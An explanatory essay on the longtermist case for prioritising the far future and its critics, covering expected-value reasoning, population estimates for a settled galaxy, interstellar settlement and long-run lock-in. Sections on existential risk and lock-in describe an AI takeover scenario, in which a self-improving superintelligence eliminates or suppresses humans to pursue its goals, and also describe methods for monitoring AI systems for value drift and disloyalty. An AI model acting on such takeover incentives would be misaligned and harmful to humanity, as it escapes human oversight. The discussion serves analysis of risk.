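# The longtermist argument from galaxy-scale futures and its critics in AI safety

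## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. It comes out of academic philosophy and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The best-known argument for it starts from how large the future could be. A stable civilization could spread across the galaxy and last for billions of years, and the people alive today would then be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lived. If something we do now makes that future slightly more likely, or slightly better, the gain summed over all those lives is enormous. Longtermists conclude that our effect on the long-run course of civilization outweighs almost everything else we do, and that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on improving it. In practice, this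 mostly means preventing catastrophes from which humanity could never recover.

### The premises

Supporters break the argument down in different ways. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, lists four steps before his conclusion. Thornley's *Summary* of a later paper gives two premises: the expected number of future lives is vast, and we can predictably improve the far future. The shorter version leaves some moral assumptions implicit, and critics often target those, so it helps to spell out five.

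The argument's first premise is that humanity, or whatever valuable successors it has, may survive for an extremely long time and in extremely large numbers.

Premise 2 is that once the world settles into certain conditions, good or bad, it may stay in them for much of that time.

Premise 3: Some acts available today change the odds of a better course rather than a worse one.

Premise 4 is that a person's well-being matters just as much if she lives a million years from now, and that it is a loss if happy people who could have existed never do.

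Premise 5: When we are unsure what our acts will lead to, we should rank them by their expected value.

The argument's conclusion is that the acts that most improve the prospects of the far future do the most good, and far more good than the best acts aimed at the present.

The listed premises do not quite establish the conclusion. A vast future multiplied by a small enough influence could still come to less than a certain benefit now, so premise 3 needs to include how large our influence is. Beckstead requires that some of our actions shape the future in "not-ridiculously-small ways", and he counts making the future one millionth better, in expectation, as large enough. The actual size of our influence is an empirical question, and much of the argument's strength depends on it.

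*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates premise 2 with a golf ball blown around a putting green by the wind. The ball rolls back and forth on the turf, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. The paper calls this a persistent state, meaning a condition that tends to last very long once it comes about. Human extinction is the obvious example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. A nudge has a lasting effect if it decides which hole the ball falls into, but its effect soon fades if the ball would keep rolling anyway.

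For premise 3, Beckstead distinguishes three kinds of benefit of a good deed. Curing a child's blindness has what he calls proximate benefits, the fairly quick and predictable ones we normally have in mind. It may also speed up development a little, because the child grows up to be more productive and the country gets richer slightly sooner. These two kinds of benefit need not change where the world ends up. For example, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later. But Beckstead thinks the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and that the one they wrote has been hard to change since. He calls such a lasting effect a trajectory change, and the longtermist argument needs trajectory changes that last much longer than any constitution has.

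### Expected value and total utilitarianism

To find the expected value of an act, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v its value. Greaves and colleagues use a lottery ticket that offers a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3. No buyer ever walks away with £3; the figure only serves to compare the ticket with other ways of spending money. In the longtermist argument, lives or amounts of well-being take the place of pounds, and the same rule means that an improbable outcome can dominate a decision if it is big enough.

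That still leaves open what to count as value. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever. A total utilitarian regards a happy life that never happens as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and if a happy person never exists, that is not worse for anyone. People who hold these two views can agree completely about how to treat people who are alive and still disagree about how bad human extinction would be.

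Premise 4 combines a claim about time with the claim that adding extra happy people makes the world better, and a reader may accept one without the other. Greaves and colleagues support the claim about time with an example in which you can spare either one person from torture a decade from now or two people from it a century from now, and nothing else depends on your choice. Surely you should spare the two. But the example concerns suffering that someone will undergo, so it doesn't support the second claim, which needs its own defence.

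According to Greaves and MacAskill (2021) in *The case for strong longtermism*, the argument needs fewer moral assumptions than one might think. They adopt total utilitarianism and expected value mainly to make the arithmetic tractable, then try relaxing them. They do consider a zero rate of pure time preference near-essential, meaning that we give a benefit no less weight merely because it comes later. They concede that the argument fails with even a modest positive rate.

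### Existential risk and AI takeover

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave many people alive. A permanent dictatorship might qualify, as might a collapse from which civilization never recovered.

Nearly all current work in this area concerns risks that people create. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) present what they call the standard argument for longtermism entirely in terms of "technological" existential risks, such as those from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

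Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all tasks at least as well as humans. Greaves and MacAskill write mostly about a later stage, artificial superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting control over humanity. In the version Greaves and MacAskill describe, a human-level system designs better versions of itself until it is superintelligent. Whatever its goals, more resources would help it achieve them and human interference would hinder it, so it has an incentive to take over the world and to eliminate or permanently suppress people. It would probably succeed because it is so much more capable than humans. AI safety researchers try to prevent takeover and less dramatic failures by ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend.

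A takeover fits the longtermist argument unusually well. Software can copy itself onto new hardware indefinitely, so a ruling AI need never die, and its goals could stay in force for as long as civilization lasts. In some takeover scenarios, the AI settles the stars in pursuit of its goals, using a huge workforce of digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers rather than biological brains. Greaves and MacAskill emphasize this possibility. A person-affecting critic can dismiss the absence of future people, but if there will be an enormous population either way, the question becomes how well it will live, which is much harder to dismiss. Whether anything running on a computer could be conscious is disputed, and this part of the argument assumes that it could, at least where the takeover leaves no large human population.

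### Strong longtermism, and the step from "best" to "ought"

Plain longtermism is a fairly modest view. Someone who holds it can be particularly concerned about both the far future and poverty, without ranking them. The argument from galaxy-scale futures is meant to establish strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

Greaves and MacAskill state it more exactly. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "The far future" here begins, say, a hundred years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career an individual should choose. Their claim is comparative, so it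 allows that near-term work can do a great deal of good. It concerns the prospects of each option given what we know at the time, since nobody can say how things will turn out.

This leaves open how far the view reaches. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. Expansive longtermism holds that the far future settles nearly every decision that nearly everyone faces. The standard argument supports only the minimal version, which could be true even if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere once the world spent perhaps 2% of its output on these risks. The expansive version would remain true even if more than half of world output already went to improving the far future. People who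 dislike longtermism often have the expansive version in mind, and Greaves and Tarsney think the arguments for it are significantly weaker.

The claims so far concern which acts are best, and it does not follow that we must perform them. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a child who wants you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch her football. Perhaps her joy would outweigh your annoyance at ruined clothes, so that wading in would have the best consequences, but most people would say you may decline. If the child is drowning, you must wade in, because the stakes are higher and the sacrifice is still small.

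Philosophers call claims about what is better "axiological" and claims about what we ought to do "deontic". Greaves and MacAskill connect the two with a principle modelled on the drowning case. Under this principle, one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, acting would break no serious moral rule (such as the rule against torture), and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They then argue that a person deciding where to donate or which career to enter meets these conditions.

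The step from what would be best to what people ought to do is open to dispute, because some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to each of an enormous number of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view would also excuse people from voting, or from fighting in a just war, where one person's contribution makes only a tiny expected difference to anybody else. The reply is good, but they admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people, and that a choice between the near and far future might differ in this respect. Beckstead avoids the problem by defending only a claim about how good it would be to shape the far future, setting aside how much anyone has to sacrifice for it.

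### A short history

The modern form of the argument dates from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). *Astronomical Waste* argues that every second humanity delays settling the surrounding galaxies, resources that could support an enormous number of lives go unused. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could cause is short by comparison. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian should care much more about whether settlement ever happens than about when, and should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" rather than push for the fastest possible technological development. The meaning of the title phrase has since shifted. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue for longtermism typically mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, rather than the loss from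 starting late.

Beckstead turned this into a book-length argument ten years later. His starting assumptions were somewhat broader than Bostrom's, and he widened the goal from avoiding existential catastrophe to improving the whole trajectory of civilization, which might include teaching the next generation slightly better values. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in his thesis and did not think others should. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill made the argument more rigorous, tried to show that it holds under many departures from utilitarianism, and added the claim about duty. The argument is now a regular subject of academic debate, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics.

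### Three ways to resist

A critic may think the argument is unsound because at least one of its premises is false. For example, the effects of what we do may fade so quickly that our influence on the near future matters most, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. Or it may be no loss if people who would have had happy lives never exist. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument is most open to challenge on three points: the estimates of how much good a given sum can do for the far future, the treatment of cluelessness (having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance), and the worry that ranking acts by expected value is fanatical when the probabilities are tiny.

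Other people find no false premise in the argument but still think its conclusion is a poor guide to action. Beckstead does not want everyone thinking about the far future all the time, and he explains why by comparison with a trader who wants the highest return but may do better by following a few simple rules than by calculating the expected return on each transaction. He even allows that helping people alive today in predictable ways may often be better advice than trying to benefit future generations, although he thinks the second goal has the stronger theoretical basis. Someone with this view disagrees with longtermists about what to do in practice, but perhaps not about anything more fundamental.

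Finally, one may accept the argument but consider it unnecessary. If advanced AI could kill or disempower people alive now, they have ample reason to prevent it, whatever happens in the next billion years. Greaves and Tarsney acknowledge the force of this objection. They write that if targeted work on technological risks is the only thing that significantly improves the far future, it would be just as true and more informative to say that those risks are what matters most. They note that the same idea comes up frequently outside academic philosophy, citing 2022 essays by Neel Nanda, Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias. Unlike the charge that the argument is unsound, this objection does not challenge longtermism itself. Longtermism's practical importance then depends on whether concern for living people justifies the same work, in the same amount.

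Many AI safety researchers are themselves longtermists, although it is hard to say how many, so the dispute is partly within one community. The links go back to at least 2013, when Beckstead finished his dissertation and Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. Beckstead was by then a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Greaves and MacAskill later listed the institute among the organisations doing AI safety research. To illustrate a career decision, they imagined a young graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research, and concluded that he would probably do more good in AI safety.

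## How many lives a settled galaxy could hold

The argument's first premise concerns how many people could live in the future. Estimates come from multiplying the number of stars people could settle by how many people could live around each one and how long those populations could last. The results run to dozens of digits, so they are easiest to write as powers of ten (10¹³ is a 1 followed by thirteen zeros).

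### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. For his first estimate he supposed that future people are digital minds. A manuscript by Robert Bradbury put the computing power available from one star at 10⁴² operations per second, if a civilization built a planet-sized computer to use its energy. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore run

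(10¹³ × 10⁴²) ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each of them lives for about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century.

The second estimate counts only biological humans. Bostrom supposed that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ of them, slightly more than Earth has today. For 10¹³ stars, that gives 10²³ people alive at any one time. He rejected a third figure, Milan Ćirković's 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumes that a civilization could put all the energy now going to waste to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that.

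Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge, but his two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, entirely because only one includes people living in computers. Both are for a supercluster that is already full, so to get the total number of future lives, we also need to know how long it stays full.

### Six scenarios

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, multiplied population by duration for futures of different sizes. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

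| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

For Earth, Newberry assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is near the low end for mammal species, and that the population stays at the 11 billion the United Nations projects for 2100. He then assumes that population grows in proportion to energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the Solar System could support around 2 × 10¹⁹ people, many of them in artificial habitats in space. He assumes this population lasts 2.5 billion years, roughly halfway between a million years and the five billion the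 Sun has left. For the Milky Way, he multiplies by the number of stars, at least 10¹¹, and moves the latest possible end of civilization to about ten trillion years from now, when very few new stars will form. To count digital minds, he assumes that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running them and that each needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

Some of this arithmetic is wrong. Multiplying 10¹⁹ people per star by 10¹¹ stars gives 10³⁰ people in the Milky Way, but Newberry has 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill reproduce his figure. The error also shows in his table, where digital minds multiply the population by 10⁴ on Earth and in the Solar System but by 10⁹ in the Milky Way, for no stated reason. Newberry also gives a galactic civilization 2.5 trillion years in his text but ten trillion in his table. He calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors. The population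 error makes the future look smaller, so it doesn't weaken the longtermist's case, but it also makes a large galactic population look far more dependent on digital minds than his method implies.

The Sun's output, the rough number of stars and the power a brain uses are measurements. The number of people that a given amount of energy would support is a guess, and so is every duration in the table (the next section covers whether a civilization could stay stable for that long). The guesses about biological people differ most, with Bostrom putting 10¹⁰ around each star and Newberry 10¹⁹. They nearly agree on digital minds. Bostrom's numbers imply 10²⁵ per star and Newberry's 10²³, and the gap almost disappears if Newberry uses all the sunlight rather than 1% of it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations in effect assume that a computer could run a mind on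 about as much energy as a brain uses, and nobody has yet run a human mind on a computer.

### Why the largest scenario decides the average

The longtermist argument uses the expected number of future lives. Someone might be almost certain that humanity will never leave Earth, but give a 1% chance to the Solar System scenario and a 0.01% chance to the Milky Way scenario, both without digital minds. Earth then contributes about 10¹⁴ lives to the expected number, the Solar System 10²⁵ and the Milky Way 10³², so the Earth-only future supplies about one part in 10¹⁸ of the total.

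Pessimism about humanity's survival does little to reduce the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of having no future people only halves that number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years gives an expected number a hundred times larger than a certainty of 10 billion per century for a million years. They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives, the number implied by a one-in-a-trillion chance of a biological civilization filling the Milky Way. Newberry's best guess is 10³⁰. Greaves and MacAskill recognize that such numbers rest on small credences in speculative scenarios, so they also test their argument with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

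The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry attributes to Brandon Carter, challenges these estimates using probability rather than astronomy. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity fills the galaxy, we are among the very first people who will ever live, which would be very unlikely if we think of ourselves as a random draw from all of them. Under this argument, the chance that the total reaches N times the number so far is 1/N.

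Newberry replies that this distribution has an infinite average, so even someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument should expect a vast future. But the average is infinite only if there is no upper limit on how many people could live. If that limit is 10⁵⁴, his figure for digital minds across every galaxy we could reach, the average is about 10¹³, which is less than Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. His other replies are better. The argument gives at most a starting point that other evidence can shift, and some philosophers hold that our existence is evidence that many people exist, which would exactly cancel the argument's effect. Few longtermists seem worried by the argument, but it remains a live objection because the principle that would cancel it is itself contentious.

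### Reaching other stars and galaxies

Most of these people can exist only if someone can reach other stars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) try to show that even other galaxies are within reach. They use what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what later engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually learn to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can perform.

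Their plan starts on Mercury, with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power a mine, which throws material into orbit around the Sun, where automated factories turn it into more solar collectors. Those send power back to the mine. Each round takes five years, but the growth is exponential, so the machines take the whole planet apart in about 31 years and surround the Sun with collectors. The energy then drives launchers that fire probes directly at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid or planet. On arrival, the replicator builds its own collectors and sends a second wave of probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

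Armstrong and Sandberg set the replicator's weight at 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. Probes that brake with nuclear fission could travel at half the speed of light and reach about 116 million galaxies. Fusion would allow 80% of light speed and 762 million galaxies, and antimatter would allow 99% and about four billion. The fusion plan needs the most energy, equal to six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980, the requirement rises to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is still a short time for a civilization that expects to last millions of years, but the estimate depends heavily on the mass of a machine nobody knows how to build.

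They consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. A probe has to carry its own fuel for stopping, and the amount rises exponentially as the engine gets worse. To stop 30 grams from 80% of light speed takes about 14 tonnes of probe with fusion and 32 million tonnes with fission. Dust is just as unforgiving. The number of probes we must launch for one to survive is

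R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous particles. On their figures, R is about 31 for the most distant galaxies at 99% of light speed. If space held ten times as much dangerous dust, it would be nearly 10¹⁵. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that in this case it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its near neighbours. It is also a guess that a machine could drift between galaxies for millions or billions of years and still work when it arrived.

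Settling the Milky Way requires much less than reaching other galaxies. Earlier work found that fairly slow ships could settle the galactic disk in 50 million to a billion years. If intergalactic travel turns out to be impossible, the argument's largest estimates no longer apply, but the table's estimate of 10³⁶ lives still does.

### The limit set by expanding space

The expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel, whatever their technology. Gravity holds groups of galaxies together, but the distances between groups are growing at an accelerating rate, and light that leaves here today will never reach the furthest ones. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can affect galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away and observe those up to 46.4 billion light years away. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the galaxies within reach are (16.5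 ÷ 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of those we can see, which is about 20 billion galaxies. Ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach half as far, and so an eighth as many galaxies, provided they keep re-accelerating, because a coasting ship loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes.

About three galaxies become unreachable every year. The reachable volume shrinks by only one part in five billion annually, so it would take 50 million years to shrink by 1%. Ord thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved our chance of success by even one part in five billion, which fits Bostrom's view that safety matters more than speed. A billion-year delay would put about 20% of the galaxies out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group would remain reachable.

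More recent astronomy supports his account of the boundary. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) and Ord both put it at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light reaching us from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, already lie beyond it.

These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl, 2005) shows how the limit changes with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 in the standard model. If w were less negative, travellers could go further, and at −1/3 or above there would be no limit.

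A civilization also might not be able to use everything it reached. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers how much matter would be lost in gathering the rest together before the expansion of the universe separates it for good. In one calculation, the civilization keeps 35% of the reachable mass after using the rest as fuel. Under harsher assumptions, it keeps 7.7%. Losses of that size barely change the exponent in an estimate of the number of possible lives.

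### If settlement is easy, where is everyone?

The Fermi question is why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, given how many places it could have started and how long it has had to spread. The easier settlement is, the harder this absence is to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg make it harder still by including other galaxies. Civilizations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million.

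Suppose a million civilizations had the chance to spread this way and would have been visible to us if they had. We would then probably see at least one unless each had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of spreading. If no such civilizations ever arose, we can't infer anything from the empty sky about how often they would spread. So the empty sky is evidence against life and expansion both being common, but we can't tell from it which one is rare.

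If intelligent life is extremely rare, the galaxies are empty and the estimates above can stand. If it is common, something reliably stops civilizations like ours, and it will probably stop us too. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this something is extinction, since it would have to happen to every civilization before its first launch, and the gap between developing dangerous technology and launching probes could be as short as a few decades. They also consider whether probes arrived long ago and remain hidden. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* develops the related idea that advanced civilizations are dormant until the universe gets colder and computation takes less energy.

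Yet the expected value remains enormous even under the discouraging explanation. A one-in-a-million chance that humanity fills the Milky Way still adds 10³⁰ lives to the average. Because the average depends so heavily on its largest scenario, evidence that this scenario is unlikely barely affects the conclusion. Supporters can call that robustness, but it also means that almost no observation could count against the premise.

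The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed a different answer in 2021. In their model, some civilizations expand quickly, visibly transform the regions they take over and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The universe will stay habitable for far longer than it has existed, so humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. The model explains this because expanding civilizations eventually occupy most of space, and any civilization that evolves independently has to do so before then. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* presents our early arrival as somewhat reassuring, because the absence of visible aliens is then less of a warning about our own prospects.

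In the model, other civilizations may take many of the 20 billion galaxies before we reach them, which would make our future smaller. Bostrom similarly noted in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that it will still be free. If others would settle those galaxies anyway, and their lives matter as much as ours, then fewer of the lives in the estimates depend on human survival.

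It is hard to know how seriously to take the grabby aliens model. We look early only if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, and nobody knows whether they can. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the deadline has only a weak effect in a simplified version of the model.

### Counting digital minds

Greaves and MacAskill take digital minds seriously because leading theories in the philosophy of mind do not tie consciousness to biology, and because computing has advanced so far in 70 years. Newberry relies on surveys about when AI will be able to do human work. These surveys are weak evidence about whether a computer could have a life that goes well or badly, because a machine might do every human job and feel nothing. Newberry allows for this by treating digital persons as somewhat less likely than AI that can do human work.

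It is also unclear how much digital people would add to the total. Newberry's method, with its arithmetic corrected, makes a digital population about 10⁴ times as large as a biological one. Bostrom's 2003 figures imply a ratio of 10¹⁵. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if we include digital ones, which implies a ratio of 10²³. Newberry warns against treating that last ratio as a general rule. Still, the three ratios span nineteen orders of magnitude, so any multiplier is a guess, regardless of the physics used to calculate it.

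Newberry treats digital minds as independent of settlement, and calls this conservative because they would make space travel easier. But the connection could also lower the estimate. Ord expects intergalactic journeys to be especially difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. They might be easy for software, since on Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers one gram of diamond could in theory hold all the world's data and the brain connections of everyone in Britain. If only machines can make the trip, and machines cannot be conscious, then a settled galaxy might contain many active machines but no conscious beings. The machines might still raise biological people when they arrived, so the estimate would not have to fall to zero, but it would fall by more than the factor that digital minds add to it.

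It is also unclear what to count. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* suggests that digital beings could be almost immortal, easy to copy and capable of much more intense pleasure than we are. Some might live in swarms with no clear definition of an individual. Newberry assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful unit. If they don't, knowing the exact exponent would help very little in estimating how much value is at stake.

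### Would they fill it?

Every row of the table assumes that people fill the available space to capacity. This is a guess about what they will want, and present trends give some reason to doubt it. Richer societies tend to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that some writers expect world population to decline indefinitely after it levels off around 2100. (The philosopher David Thorstad also objects to longtermists' population assumptions, as part of a wider argument about extinction risk.)

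Armstrong and Sandberg argue that at least some people will want to expand, and that the project will come to take so few resources that a small group could start it: utilitarians who want more happy lives, a religious movement, or dissidents who want to get away from everyone else. To prevent expansion, the majority would have to stay home and also stop every such group, and the surest way to stop them is to reach the other galaxies first. I see no obvious flaw in this case for expansion.

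 It gives much less reason to expect that the settlers would fill what they took.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that a civilization with no use for the universe might still station "police probes" throughout it to keep others out. It would then occupy every galaxy it could reach but leave nearly all of them empty. Hanson has argued that competition would prevent this, because the settlers who spread fastest and use the most resources would come to outnumber the rest. But that process needs many generations of colonies, each copying itself and moving on. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three rounds of copying are enough to reach every star, which leaves little time for those settlers to become the majority. Hanson's argument for a full galaxy is therefore weaker if settlement is easy.

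The estimates would still be very large if people filled only part of the galaxy. If they used a billionth of the Milky Way's capacity, Newberry's biological figure would fall from 10³⁶ lives to 10²⁷, which is still ten trillion times his figure for Earth. The estimates are more vulnerable to a single cause that keeps numbers low everywhere. The group that launches the first probes might prefer wilderness to people and build that preference into the replicators. Because there are so few rounds of copying, the preference could persist even in the last galaxy they reach.

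## Whether a civilization could keep its course for billions of years

The longtermist argument needs its second premise, about persistent states, because long survival isn't enough. If a civilization lasted ten trillion years but changed direction every few centuries, whatever we do today would soon stop making a difference to it.

Greaves and MacAskill describe history as a path through the space of all the states the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a region of that space. Once the path enters the region, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The region may be large, so a world in a persistent state can still change in many ways.

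One such region would not be enough. If every path ended up in the same place, nothing we did would matter in the long run. Greaves and MacAskill therefore suppose that there are at least two persistent states, that they differ significantly in value, that the world has not yet entered any of them, and that some act available now changes the odds. Say the act raises the chance of the better state by δ and lowers the chance of the worse one by the same amount. If the two states produce v₁ and v₂ units of value per century, and each lasts T centuries, the expected gain is

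δ × (v₁ − v₂) × T

The gain is zero if the states are equally good, and modest if they don't last. (Whether anyone can know the size or sign of δ is a separate problem, which comes later.)

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill says he thinks extinction, the usual example of a persistent state, is less special than it looks because other civilizations could take our place. He guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species eventually rebuilding civilization. If none did, he thinks there would be about a 50% chance of aliens settling our part of the cosmos. On those numbers, our region would stay empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth roughly 75% less than it would be if extinction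 left the region permanently empty.

An AI takeover probably wouldn't leave our region of space empty, so people who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future already assume that one lasting civilization can be predictably better than another. MacAskill makes this argument against longtermists who say that extinction is the only thing we can permanently affect.

### What a billion-year order requires

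Suppose a political order has the same chance p of ending in every year. The chance that it survives n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its expected life in years, counting the one in which it falls, is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

If a civilization's order has a 1% chance of ending each year, its expected life is a century, about as long as the Aztec empire lasted. A yearly chance of 0.1% gives a thousand years. For an expected life of a billion years, the yearly chance must be about one in a billion, and even then the order has only a 37% chance of reaching its billionth year. Raising that to 90% requires a yearly chance of about one in ten billion, which must cover every cause combined, including invasion, disaster, revolt and a change of mind.

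Nothing humans have built has kept its course for anywhere near billions of years. But an unlikely case can dominate the average, as it does with population. If someone is 90% sure that p, the yearly chance of a civilization losing its course, can never fall below one in a thousand, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a billion, the expected life is about 100 million years. The longtermist still has to justify the 10%, since no past society provides evidence for it.

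### How AI could hold values fixed

The most detailed attempt to supply that evidence is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023). Lock-in means that a civilization's goals or institutions become fixed for a very long time. The paper defines it as happening at a moment if the long-run outcome of some important feature of the future was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Ord had defined it as a condition in which key features are almost impossible to change, but that definition is hard to apply because it is unclear who would be making the change. For example, AI systems built to dislike a reform may be able to carry it out but will never do so.

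The paper assumes AGI that costs no more than human labour, but not superintelligence. It has to show that such AI could store a set of values, act on them without drifting, and survive any outside disruption.

Storing what an institution's founders wanted is the easy part of keeping it on course. Writing preserves very little of what a person thinks, so we can't find out what the Bible's authors would have said about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. If engineers learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, the founders could leave copies of themselves. Otherwise, they could explain their wishes to an AI at length, working through edge cases, and store that AI.

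Computers can then keep the data intact through error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies and going with the majority. If damage hits each copy independently with a chance of 1%, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Duplicating the parts of a calculation enough times protects it in the same way. A computation of w steps then takes about w × log(w) steps, which is practical even for enormous w. This protection requires errors to be independent, and a meteor that hits a building destroys every copy in it. If the copies are spread across the Earth and later across space, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all.

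Error correction guarantees that a program runs correctly, but not that it will have the same goals after a million years, because an AI that deals with the world has to learn, and learning changes it. Humans seem to hold their values as a scattered collection of habits and intuitions, which new experiences shift. If AI systems hold theirs the same way, their goals could shift too. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any single system, so they look for ways a whole institution could catch such changes.

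The main safeguard against drift is to keep the original system. When a hard decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift and tells it only what it needs to know. It is better to start many copies and give each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If the verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong. Systems doing routine work return frequently to a tested state. Those that need long experience, such as researchers, answer to copies that spend much less time on the subject and must approve each new design. Other systems put the experienced ones through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

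Some argument might still change the mind of every copy that hears it. The institution could then ban the argument, or even forbid philosophy altogether or halt technology so that no new dilemma ever arises. An incoherent set of values could last indefinitely this way, because nobody would be allowed to think about it. But complex life on Earth has perhaps one or two billion years left, and a civilization that halts technology too early will still be on Earth when complex life can no longer survive there.

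All this assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI systems can be human-level, their values need only be close to the founders', and they needn't keep up with rival AI because a dominant institution could forbid it. That leaves time for slow and expensive methods. If alignment fails anyway, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world, and they leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after that.

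### Disasters, rebels and aliens

Ord puts the risk that nature destroys humanity or permanently ruins civilization at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. If natural disasters were the only threat, civilization would last about a million years on average. AI systems should survive these disasters better than we would, partly because they don't catch diseases. Large asteroid impacts and eruptions were global disasters in the past mainly because dust blocked sunlight for years, which would matter little to a civilization with nuclear power.

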